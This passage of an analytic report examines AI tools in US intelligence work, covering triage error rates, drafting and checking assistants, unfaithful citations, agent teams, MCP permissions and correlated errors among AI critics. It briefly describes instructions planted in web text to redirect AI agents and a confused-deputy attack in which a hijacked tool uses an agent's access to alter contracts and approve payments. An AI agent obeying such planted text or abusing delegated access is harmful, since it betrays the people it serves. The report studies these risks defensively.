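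The NGA says Maven has helped military commands achieve accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, but it gives no numbers. In earlier tests, made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and it did worse outside the desert settings that dominated its training data. Models have improved a great deal since, so those percentages are a poor guide to its current performance. The weakness in unfamiliar terrain is more likely to last, because it comes from gaps in the training images.

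Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, shows why one score is not enough to judge a detection system. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of Maven's detections there were wrong, but that during a live raid an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Low precision can be acceptable if people have time to check the detections. *Point, click, destroy* reports ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine, long after Maven's arrival. At that rate, searching a 50-by-50-kilometre area would produce 25,000 false alarms, which could have overwhelmed the people checking them. The per-kilometre figure is second-hand and comes without a matching count of real objects found.

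Outside reviews have not established how well Maven sorts incoming material. In February 2026 inspectors general found that the NGA had made significant progress in bringing Maven into its work but had no formal process for deciding which capabilities to develop first, according to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The full report, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, is classified. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate. That finding is weak evidence of how well Maven sorts, because strikes depend on many decisions made after the sorting.

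The NGA also accredits models at different levels. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that the first level covers documentation and staff training, the second covers the training data, and only the third compares a model's outputs with its inputs. A model could therefore hold a basic accreditation before anyone had examined its error rate under the scheme. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them used in NGA Maven, but Whitworth did not give their levels. A further campaign to accredit computer-vision models ran until 21 July 2026, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

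### Osiris

The CIA's Osiris does a similar job for open-source material, meaning text that anyone can read or buy. It writes annotated summaries and has a chatbot that lets analysts ask follow-up questions. It runs on several commercial language models, which the CIA declined to name. Osiris had thousands of users by May 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

The Aspen Institute (2024) explained that the language model works on material that other AI tools have already processed. An important local news story can therefore be lost if an earlier tool mistranslates or misfiles it, or if the language model leaves it out of the summary. The annotations help an analyst check what the summary includes, but they don't show her what is missing. She can partly make up for this by asking the chatbot about rail traffic near the garrison, but only if she already suspects that the trains matter.

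Neither Fortune nor the Aspen Institute gave an error rate for Osiris. A useful test would be to have experienced analysts list what mattered in a day's raw material on one country, then count how many of the listed items appeared in the summary.

### Finding what the machine left out

When a machine raises a false alarm, a person sees it. In 2026 a US military analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst passed this on as a normal report. Boarding teams were preparing and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which relayed CNN's reporting. The error came from a chatbot's analysis rather than from triage, but officials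 caught it because somebody was about to act on it.

If the ranking program rejects the clerk's call, nobody prepares an operation, so nobody asks to see the evidence. The agency may learn of the miss only after the brigade has moved, or never, if nobody goes back to find the call. Analysts who trust the system are less likely to look for missed items, which is a form of automation bias.

Analysts can re-examine rejected material if the agency keeps it. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that most of the NGA's "eureka moments" come well after collection, when a hint from another source sends analysts back to stored images. These searches recover individual items but do not show how many other useful items remain in storage.

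To estimate that, an agency can have people read a random sample of the rejected items, but important items are so rare that the sample may contain none. In the worked example, the system rejects 989,530 items, of which 25 matter, or about one in 40,000. If reviewers read 10,000 of them, nearly as many as the system flagged, they have a 78 per cent chance of finding nothing important. Finding nothing would also be weak evidence that the system had missed little. Even if it had missed nearly 300 important items, reducing its recall from 95 per cent to just over 60, reviewers would still find none about one time in twenty.

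Reviewers can estimate misses more precisely in the same reading time by taking more of the sample from just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and correcting for the uneven sampling. They can also pool samples over several months, as long as the model has not changed. Some of the sample should still come from the very bottom of the ranking, because the model may give very low scores to items it has never learned to recognise. Reviewers should not see the scores, because they might assume a low-scoring item is dull before reading it.

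### Threats unlike the old ones

A model trained on past labels learns what analysts used to consider important. Suppose every missile movement in its training data involved fuel trucks and flat wagons. If a brigade now moves its missiles in refrigerated food lorries, the model may give the lorries a very low score. It could still achieve 95 per cent recall on a test of old cases.

Retraining can reinforce a filter's mistakes. Analysts read the items that the system flags, and their reactions become the labels for training the next model. If the system rejects images of food lorries, no analyst sees them or labels them as important, so the new model learns to ignore them too. Showing analysts a random sample of rejected material helps to correct this, as do reports from spies or allies that did not pass through the same filter.

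In 2025 Maven was still mainly a tool for finding things it had been trained to recognise, according to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). Whitworth wanted its next stage to detect anomalies, such as a truck in an unexpected place or a weapons plant that suddenly goes quiet. Anomaly detection could catch the food lorries if they turned up at a missile garrison at night, but it would also flag plenty of harvests, public holidays and road repairs. Most unusual things are harmless, so precision will probably fall unless analysts can supply a good record of normal activity at each site.

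### Material planted by an adversary

The brigade's commander may know that machines are watching. He could park inflatable launchers in the open to attract attention, or disguise real ones as civilian vehicles. Whitworth noted that adversaries often try to hide the objects his analysts seek.

Decoys can do damage even if they fool no analysts. If an adversary gets 5,000 fakes past the threshold in the worked example, the reading pile grows by almost half and precision drops to about 3 per cent. An office that can read only 10,000 items then has to leave more than a third of the pile unread, which may include real warnings. Raising the threshold to shrink the pile would also discard more genuine items.

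Planted material can reach open-source tools more easily, because anyone can publish. In 2025 the pro-Russian Pravda network was spreading the same claims across many websites in dozens of languages. A ranking program that treats repetition as a sign of importance could push such a claim to the top, and a summary might present one source as several independent ones. Planted text can also contain instructions meant to redirect an AI agent, which becomes a danger once agents act on what they read.

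An adversary who knew what analysts were searching for could target planted material much better. The intruders who broke into the CIA and ODNI's open-source system in November may have had a chance to learn this, though no public account describes them using searches to plant material.

Counting copies as one source would reduce the effect of the flooding. Requiring independent confirmation before an item can rank highly would reduce it further, and Whitworth told Defense One that his analysts always look for corroboration before they brief a commander or the president. But applying that requirement during sorting could keep the first true report of a surprise from ranking highly, because it often comes from one person and nobody else can confirm it yet.

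## How AI drafts assessments and checks them against analytic standards

The CIA plans to build AI assistants into its analytic platforms. They would draft text, including key judgments, and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. Drafting software has to turn the reports it has found into a plausible account. Checking is a separate job because the software has to find what is wrong with such an account, often by looking for reports that the drafting software never retrieved.

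### From a question to a draft

If an analyst asks an AI assistant whether a missile brigade is preparing to move to the border, the assistant should search only the reports she is cleared to read. A colleague with different clearances could therefore ask the same question and get a different draft.

Before an analyst asks a question, software splits the reports into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts her question the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest, so it can find a report about "rolling stock" when she types "trains". Splitting the reports can lose information. If an intercept mentions a wagon booking in one passage and the exercise it is for in the next, the search may return only the booking.

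The language model then drafts a paragraph from the chosen passages, with instructions to open with a key judgment and cite a source for every factual statement. The analyst checks the paragraph against the sources and edits it, and a tool compares the edited version with the tradecraft standards. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suggests that software could also check the draft's classification.

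The NSA has worked on retrieval for this purpose. Four research institutions built a prototype for intelligence analysts, according to *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technology journal, The Next Wave. At a summer workshop in 2024, more than 40 specialists also tried to automate a "daily report" tailored to each analyst's needs. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's research directorate, wrote that they made significant progress.

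Managers in the US and Australian agencies were more cautious at the time. SCSP found that they had banned generative AI, severely limited it, or kept it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. It urged them to automate more of the process, and suggested that analytic review could become more efficient because it involves so much human redundancy. Some of that redundancy is useful, though, since reviewers from different offices may find different faults.

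### A short draft and its faults

Suppose the assistant produces this paragraph:

> The missile brigade is moving to the border. Its fuel trucks have left the garrison (imagery report), its missiles are on rail wagons (intercept) and its officers have had their leave cancelled (informant's report). We have high confidence that it will probably arrive within two weeks.

The claim about the missiles is unsupported. In the intercept, a railway clerk confirms a booking of wagons but does not mention missiles. The citation leads to a real report, so a program that only looks up report numbers would pass the claim. A checker has to compare the claim with the passage it cites.

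The last sentence mixes likelihood with confidence. Software could catch this with a simple rule that flags any sentence containing both "confidence" and a likelihood term such as "probably". The opening also presents a forecast as a fact. This is harder to catch with a rule, because "is moving" would be fine if a satellite had photographed the brigade on the road.

The draft also fails to consider an alternative explanation, the army's spring exercise, but this omission doesn't make any single sentence wrong. A checker can find the omission only if it has information about the exercise or prompts the analyst to think of other explanations.

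A corrected version might read:

> The missile brigade will probably move to the border within two weeks. Its fuel trucks have left the garrison (imagery report), a railway clerk has confirmed a booking of wagons nearby (intercept), and an informant at brigade headquarters says officers' leave has been cancelled (informant's report). The army's spring exercise could also explain these facts, but the brigade travelled by road to its last three exercises (earlier imagery reports). We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests mainly on the wagon booking, and we have no recent image of the missile shelters.

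The correction needed a new fact, that the brigade usually drives to its exercises. Without it, the analyst would have had little reason to think a redeployment more likely than an exercise and should have lowered her estimate, perhaps to a "roughly even chance". A checker that looks only for a mention of an alternative would pass the draft if she added a sentence about the exercise and left "probably" unchanged. The draft would then look more careful but still give the reader the wrong odds.

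### Evidence that fits both explanations

A list of supporting facts can look strong even when the facts would be about as common under a rival explanation. Suppose an analyst thinks a missile unit is equally likely to be redeploying or holding an exercise. If fuel trucks leave the garrison in 90 per cent of redeployments and 85 per cent of exercises, seeing them leave should raise her estimate of a redeployment from 50 to only about 51 per cent. If missiles leave their shelters in 80 per cent of redeployments but only 10 per cent of exercises, an image of empty shelters should raise it from 50 to 89 per cent. A useful checker would therefore recommend looking at the shelters instead of citing more reports about trucks.

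*GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that does part of this. In one scenario, an analyst wrote two opposing five-year judgments about the supply of rare-earth magnets, drawing on five public assessments, including studies by RAND and the US Department of Energy. The tool retrieved evidence for each judgment and listed it in a table, one piece per row, marking how each piece bore on both judgments. Neither judgment was well supported. Much of the evidence described problems that both assumed, such as limited domestic magnet production, so it could not show which was right.

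A checker should produce findings like this, which an assistant asked only to support one of the judgments could easily have missed. The scenario shows how the tool works but does not measure how often it classifies evidence correctly.

The example also shows why a checker needs its own search. If retrieval missed the report on the spring exercise, a checker that reads only the retrieved passages will miss it too. A second model from another company would not help unless it also searched for evidence against the draft.

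### REASON, a programme for checking drafts

In 2023, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research agency, set out to build this kind of checker through a programme called REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online). An analyst would press a button and receive comments on her draft, much as she does from a grammar checker, according to the programme's web page, *REASON*. The software would not write reports.

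SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON)* (2023) reproduces a notice that required developers to build software with three functions. The software had to find relevant evidence that the draft left out, including contrary evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning, and turn these findings into comments that would help the analyst improve the report. IARPA linked the programme to ICD 203 because argument is central to its standards.

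The programme's manager, Steven Rieber, had a doctorate in philosophy and had worked on analytic standards at ODNI, where he introduced analysts to structured techniques, such as comparing the evidence with several hypotheses. He said in DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel reports* that the techniques took too much time for busy analysts. He wanted REASON to apply some of them automatically.

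Rieber gave the example of a tool that finds an overlooked report contradicting the draft, which leads the analyst to lower her confidence. He considered checking reasoning harder than checking grammar because reasoning about complex issues has no comparable formal rules. He also thought it was safer than automating the whole report, since a system that wrote reports by itself would have to be "just about perfect". An analyst can ignore a bad comment, but if most comments are bad, she will probably start ignoring the good ones too, so a checker needs reasonable precision.

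To explain why the tool was needed, IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cited Curveball, the informant whose fabricated reports provided virtually all of the US intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. Officials discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers did not learn of the signs that he was lying. A checker might have pointed out that nearly every report came from one man. But it could have found the doubts about him only if somebody had put them in a collection it could search, and it could not have made a manager pass them on.

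IARPA planned to have an independent team test whether the tools helped analysts. A small test can reveal a large benefit but not a modest one. If testers judged each of 20 drafts once and found that the tools' comments had improved 14, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. They could narrow the range by using more drafts or having several analysts work on each one.

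They would also need a way to score an argument. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* tested ICD 203 as a scoring instrument on self-contained reasoning problems with a known standard for a good solution, and found limits to how reliably people could apply it. Arguments in general are similarly hard to score. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (2024) drew on a survey that sorted the field's work under 15 notions of quality, from logical soundness to persuasiveness. A checker trained to reward persuasive writing could make a weak assessment more dangerous.

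The outcome of REASON is unknown. DefenseScoop reported that it was planned in two phases, of 24 and 18 months. If work began in the second half of 2023, the programme should end in the first half of 2027. IARPA still describes it in the future tense and lists no contractors, results or end date. It may have ended early, since IARPA tests each technical approach every six to twelve months and drops those that miss their targets. According to ExecutiveGov, the agency announced five new AI programmes in April 2026. None of them is for checking drafts.

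Commercial models have also changed what such a programme needs to achieve. Rieber said at the start that the technology did not exist, but an analyst can now ask any capable language model to criticise a draft and get a sensible-looking reply in seconds. It is harder to establish whether the criticism is correct and whether analysts write better assessments after reading it. IARPA's independent tests could still show both, if it publishes them.

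### Invented and unfaithful citations

Agencies can largely prevent invented citations by having ordinary software check every identifier against the database. That check misses unfaithful citations, such as the one for the claim that the brigade's missiles were on wagons, because the reports they point to are real. A person or a model has to read the source to catch them.

Lawyers encountered this problem early. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer, a method their suppliers had advertised as a way to prevent invented cases. The tools gave false information, or cited sources that did not support their statements, in between 17 and 33 per cent of answers.

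In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists judge more than 3,000 answers about the news from four consumer assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers.

Both studies predate today's models, which probably make fewer such errors, and neither used intelligence reports. An agency's assistant has some advantages over a consumer one because it searches a controlled collection and can return no answer when it finds nothing. But intelligence reports are often ambiguous, and their caveats are easy to lose in a summary. An agency would have to measure the error rate on its own reports.

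Even a low error rate matters in a long product. If a model misstates 2 per cent of its sources and the errors are independent, a draft with 30 citations has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one misstatement. An analyst who checks only ten of the citations will often miss the error. Checking all 30 takes time, which an agency should subtract from the time the assistant saved.

### What a model means by "likely"

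ICD 203, ODNI's directive on analytic standards, defines "likely" as a 55 to 80 per cent chance. A model may use the word for chances outside that range because it learned from novels, news stories and company reports whose authors weren't following the directive.

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal ran a version of Sherman Kent's exercise on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the models what probabilities words such as "likely" convey and compared the answers with people's. The models agreed with people on some words but not others, and their answers could change when the researchers put the words in a Chinese context.

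*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the ten models it tested interpreted uncertain statements much as people did, but that their interpretations shifted depending on whether the statement was actually true. A model that checks drafts should report how probable the analyst's "likely" makes an event sound to a reader. If its estimate rises because the model already rates the judgement as true, the estimate no longer reflects only the draft's wording.

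Agencies can reduce the inconsistency by having the model produce a numerical probability and using ordinary software to convert it to the matching term in ODNI's table. An estimate of 70 per cent would then always appear as "likely", though the estimate itself could still be wrong.

Forecasting contests measure how accurate stated probabilities are. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported that the best language model scored 0.101 and a group of expert human forecasters scored 0.081. Based on its trend line, it projected that models would match the experts around November 2026.

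Those results suggest that models can produce useful probabilities for public questions with clear answers, but they are weaker evidence about all-source assessments. Ellison (2026) pointed out in *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* that many intelligence questions concern events so particular that little comparable data exists. The brigade, for example, may have redeployed only twice in 20 years. An agency could still check whether events its model rates "likely" happen often enough by pooling many judgements across subjects, but it would have to keep the model's original estimate as well as the analyst's edited one.

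### Asking the same question twice

An analyst who asks an assistant the same question about the brigade on Monday and Tuesday may get different answers. New reports may justify the change, but the answer can also change when no new reports have arrived.

Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, saw this inconsistency when they asked Microsoft's Copilot twice, on different days, which military documents would benefit from summaries. The second time, it added several kinds of document, including reviews written after operations, for no apparent reason. This is only one anecdote about an old model, and the added suggestions did not contradict the earlier ones. A change from "likely" to "unlikely" in an assessment would be more serious.

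Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations. Operators can set it to always take the most probable piece, but this does not guarantee identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one open model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different replies. The replies differed because the way the server grouped requests from different users slightly changed the arithmetic. After the company rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 replies were identical.

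Getting identical replies to identical requests is useful for an audit, but analysts may phrase the same question differently. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to respond to a fictional military crisis, and all five gave answers that differed in substance between runs. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency than the randomness in text generation did.

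For an assessment, the agency should care most about whether the judgement changes between runs. Suppose a model answers "likely" in seven runs out of ten and "roughly even chance" in the other three. Two analysts who each ask once will get the same term only 58 per cent of the time, and either could reasonably assume that the model consistently gives the answer she received. She could see the spread by running the question ten times on the same documents, with a few different wordings.

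She should not mistake agreement between runs for accuracy, or the spread of answers for the uncertainty about the brigade. If the search misses the report on the exercise every time, the model may call a redeployment "likely" in all ten runs and be overconfident in each. Repeated runs also matter when agencies compare tools. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that models' maths scores could change by several percentage points when researchers changed only the random seed, the number that sets a model's random choices. An agency that tests two assistants only once each may buy the one that scored higher by chance.

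### Writing with and without a model

An agency could test whether drafting assistants improve assessments by giving working analysts the same reports and having half the analysts write without a model. If any agency has run such a trial, it has not made the result widely known.

*SmartBook* (2023) describes a system that drafts situation reports from news coverage, organised around strategic questions and with sources attached. Its developers consulted intelligence analysts on the design. In an editing study, an expert removed less than 2.5 per cent of the generated text. The drafts may have been good, or the expert may have been reluctant to delete sentences that read well. The study had no comparison group writing from scratch, so it cannot show whether the system led to a better report than an analyst would have written alone.

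*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment in which 453 professionals outside intelligence did short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases, brief reports and delicate emails. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40 per cent less time than those without it, and evaluators rated the quality of their work 18 per cent higher. The tasks resemble the editing and summarising that analysts do, but the participants did not have to weigh conflicting secret reports.

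*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, is a closer match. It reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks about developing a new product, consultants who used GPT-4 finished about 25 per cent faster and produced much better work. The researchers also designed a task on which they expected the model to fail. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone led to the wrong answer, and consultants had to read the interviews closely to correct it.

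Consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand task were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. An all-source analyst does similar work when she notices that an informant's remark changes the meaning of a satellite image. Today's models would probably solve the brand task, so the 19-point gap is out of date. The greater concern for an intelligence agency is that graders rated the recommendations written with GPT-4 more highly even when they were wrong.

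## How a supervised team of agents would work, and how its errors build up

The CIA expects its officers to run teams of AI agents within a decade, but press accounts of its plans do not explain how a team would divide the work on an assessment. The team in the following example is invented.

### A team at work on the brigade

An officer asks the team to judge whether the missile brigade is preparing to move to the border within two weeks, and to test at least one other explanation. She lets the agents search public web pages and the reports she is cleared to read. They must stop for her approval when they have a plan, before they request new collection, and before a draft leaves the team.

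| Agent | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating | Divides the goal into tasks and assigns them | The other agents' results |
| Search | Finds relevant reports | Intercepts and informants' reports |
| Imagery | Compares imagery reports by date and place | Imagery reports |
| Web | Looks for local news and posts | Public pages |
| Hypothesis | Proposes explanations and what each predicts | Results from the four agents above |
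| Critic | Looks for errors and contrary evidence | Its own search of all the permitted reports |
| Drafting | Writes the assessment | Evidence the critic has examined |

The officer notices that the coordinating agent's plan omits the army's exercise calendar, so she adds it and approves the rest. The search agent finds the wagon booking and the report of cancelled leave, and the imagery agent finds that the fuel trucks have gone. The hypothesis agent compares two possible explanations, a redeployment and the spring exercise. Empty missile shelters would best distinguish the two, but the latest image of the shelters is nine days old. The coordinating agent writes a request for a new satellite pass and waits for the officer to approve it.

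Cloud hides the garrison, so the team must continue without a new image. The critic finds reports that the brigade drove to its last three exercises, and the drafting agent writes, with low confidence, that a move is likely. The officer checks the paragraph against its sources and sends it to other offices for coordination, as she would with her own draft.

Dividing the work among agents lets several searches run at once, and each agent needs access to only part of the agency's data. But each agent depends on what the others pass on.

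Suppose the informant also told an allied service about the cancelled leave, and the ally sent the claim to Washington under its own report number. The search agent returns both reports, and the hypothesis agent treats them as two independent sources. If officers are three times as likely to lose their leave before a redeployment as before an exercise, one report should raise the probability of a redeployment from 50 to 75 per cent, while two independent reports would raise it to 90 per cent. The drafting agent therefore writes "very likely" when the evidence supports only "likely".

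Every step after the search correctly uses the material it received. If the critic only compares each citation with its report, it will pass both citations, because both reports are real and the draft quotes them accurately.

### Reaching the data through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for the requests that agents send to search tools and databases, and for the replies. The company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and the DIA is adopting it.

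According to the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the model turns a user's question into a structured request, and a client program converts the request into the protocol's format. A program called a server matches the request to a suitable tool, such as a search of rail movements by date and district. The tool runs and its result goes back to the model.

A common format appeals to an agency with many old databases because it leaves fewer connections to build. Linking five AI applications directly to eight databases could take 40 separate connectors. With a common format, the agency needs one client for each application and one server for each database, or 13 pieces of software. GovCIO reported in August that the DIA's new platform is due to include an MCP connection to some of the agency's legacy data. Kinney, the DIA's AI chief, said the agency still had to build up the means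 to test agents and monitor them continuously.

MCP standardises how an agent makes a request, but largely leaves each developer to decide who may make one. The NSA warned that authorisation is optional and that many versions do not check who is connecting. The protocol also has no way for programs to exchange role-based permissions when they connect. After a user approves a server, it can often gain new abilities without further approval. An intelligence agency would have to add the missing controls itself.

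### Access limits that follow the agent

Suppose a second officer, who is not cleared to read the informant's reports, asks the same team about the brigade. The search agent serves the whole office, so its account can open every file. The agent finds the report on cancelled leave and returns a summary. The officer has learned something she was not cleared to know, although she did nothing wrong and nobody broke into the system.

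Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with more privileges to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of an agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can use the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The activity looks legitimate in the records because a trusted agent carried it out.

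To prevent this, the agency can give each agent its own identity and require it to name the officer it serves in every request. The database then releases only what both the agent and the officer may see. It should check permissions on every request, because the officer may change jobs or lose a clearance while the agents are working. The Australian Signals Directorate warned that if a system checks permissions only at the start, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. Agents should also be unable to change their own permissions.

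Agents pass text to one another, so restricting access to the databases is not enough. The drafting agent cannot open the informant's file, but the search agent can send it a summary of that file. Each passage therefore has to carry the restrictions of its source, and a summary of five reports has to carry the restrictions of all five.

This protects the informant but gives the second officer a weaker assessment. Her team would judge the brigade without knowing about the cancelled leave, and its draft could look complete. People working in secret compartments already face this problem and sometimes solve it by asking a cleared colleague to read the draft. A team of agents would need a similar way to reach a cleared reviewer without revealing what the hidden report contains.

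The Australian guidance also recommends using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The NSA co-wrote it, along with cyber agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. An assessment of a missile brigade is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive, so US intelligence agencies are planning to use agents for work that the NSA's general advice rules out. The guidance is for many kinds of organisation, and an agency with its own secure network may be able to justify using agents more widely. It would first need to show which of the risks its network removes. A secure network makes it harder for outsiders to get in, but it doesn't prevent an agent from counting one informant twice.

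### Twenty steps, with and without a critic

Suppose the brigade team takes 20 steps: one plan, eight searches, six readings of imagery reports, four comparisons of evidence and one draft. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, the figure drops to 36 per cent.

A critic that examines every step and corrects 80 per cent of the errors would reduce a 1 per cent error rate per step to 0.2 per cent. The chance of getting all 20 steps right would rise from 82 to 96 per cent. But a critic with the same blind spots as the other agents might correct only 30 per cent of their errors. The error rate would then be 0.7 per cent, and the chance of getting every step right would rise only to 87 per cent.

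| Reliability of each step | No critic | Critic catches 80% of errors | Critic catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 96% | 87% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% | 49% |

More steps also make an error more likely. If each step is 99 per cent reliable and there is no critic, a team has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

These figures assume that an error at one step does not make errors at other steps more or less likely. They also assume that the critic is equally likely to catch any error, properly corrects each one it catches and never introduces an error into a correct step. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true.

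Linked errors can even make a team look better on this measure. A team might misunderstand one assignment in 20 and get every step of it wrong, but make no mistakes on the other 19. It would then get 95 per cent of its steps right and complete 95 per cent of its assignments without error, far more than the 36 per cent in the table. An agency therefore cannot work out a team's reliability from the average reliability of its steps. It has to test the team on complete assignments with known answers and count how many the team gets right.

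It should also record which errors affect the key judgment. Misreading one of six images of the same garrison may make no difference, but counting the informant twice changes the odds reported to the policymaker.

### Critics that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that using another company's model as a critic gives less independence than one might hope. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably cluster on them too. But more accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for models having the same developer.

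Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A critic in the brigade team could likewise approve a flawed inference that it would have made itself.

The pattern has persisted in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each was right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means two models always err together.

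As a rough calculation, suppose a model and the critic checking it are each wrong 8 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the critic would be right in 92 per cent of the cases the first model got wrong, and could correct them. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be right in only about 40 per cent of them. In the 20-step example, catching 40 per cent of errors would raise the chance of a faultless run from 82 to 89 per cent, while catching 92 per cent would raise it to 98 per cent. The test involved choosing between answers rather than checking intelligence, so the correlation might be higher or lower in an agency's work.

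Adding more critics has limited value when their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of ten judges built from smaller models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. They estimated that the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, using the formula 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21). By the same formula, 1,000 judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five. The estimate of 3.5 describes how much information the panel's votes contain, so it does not mean that any three or four judges could replace the panel.

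This weakens one of the safeguards in the Australian guidance, which recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. If the agents run on similar models, four approvals may provide little more assurance than one.

Weaker models shared few errors with the strongest ones, with an average correlation of only 0.07, but they were wrong about a third of the time. By the same kind of calculation, a weak critic would catch a little over half of a strong model's errors and wrongly dispute about a third of its correct answers. Over the brigade team's 20 steps, it would raise six or seven false objections, though the team makes a real error in only about one run in five. On one test, adding weak models to a panel of strong ones slightly improved its majority vote, but the GPT, Claude and Grok trio still did better by itself.

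Even a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of system, called decision models, made correlated errors. It covered only two decision models, too few to generalize to the whole type.

A critic can be more independent if it uses different evidence or a different method. Ordinary software could compare the origins of the two reports on cancelled leave and flag that both came from the same informant, if the ally's report identified him in some way. A transport specialist could point out that the wagons are too short for a launcher. Neither check relies on a second language model to catch what the first one missed.

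### Snow Globe and tests of longer work

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, December 2025) describes a small trial of people working with AI in a war game. The paper appeared in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*. The CIA's Digital Futures team designed the game with In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Three of the paper's five authors also wrote the proposal for teams that act without escalating decisions.

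In April 2025, six players worked with each other and with AI assistants to plan a response to an international crisis. Each player chose assistants from six personas, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive option and a Tactician that focused on immediate problems. Players used the assistants, which ran on GPT-4o, to learn the scenario, look up facts, compare options and write recommendations.

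Players gave the experience an average of 4.25 out of 5. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said the assistants had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number.

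A few people in the trial liked working this way, but because no group played without AI, the trial does not show whether they made better decisions. "Seemed accurate" is also weak evidence in a game about countries with invented names. Brennan and colleagues regarded hallucination, a model's tendency to make up plausible material, as an advantage in war games because it lets the software fill in a fictional world, but in an assessment of the brigade the same tendency could produce a train that does not exist.

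The players' behavior is more informative than their ratings. Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Long answers sometimes put players off even when the content was useful. An officer supervising several agents would have far more text to read than these players did.

In tests before the game, answers from a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation even when this did not fit the persona. A larger model's answers drifted less. An agency looking for rival explanations might create several hypothesis agents by giving one model different roles, such as "sceptic" and "military planner". The agents would have different tasks but could still share the model's tendencies, which would make their agreement look more independent than it was.

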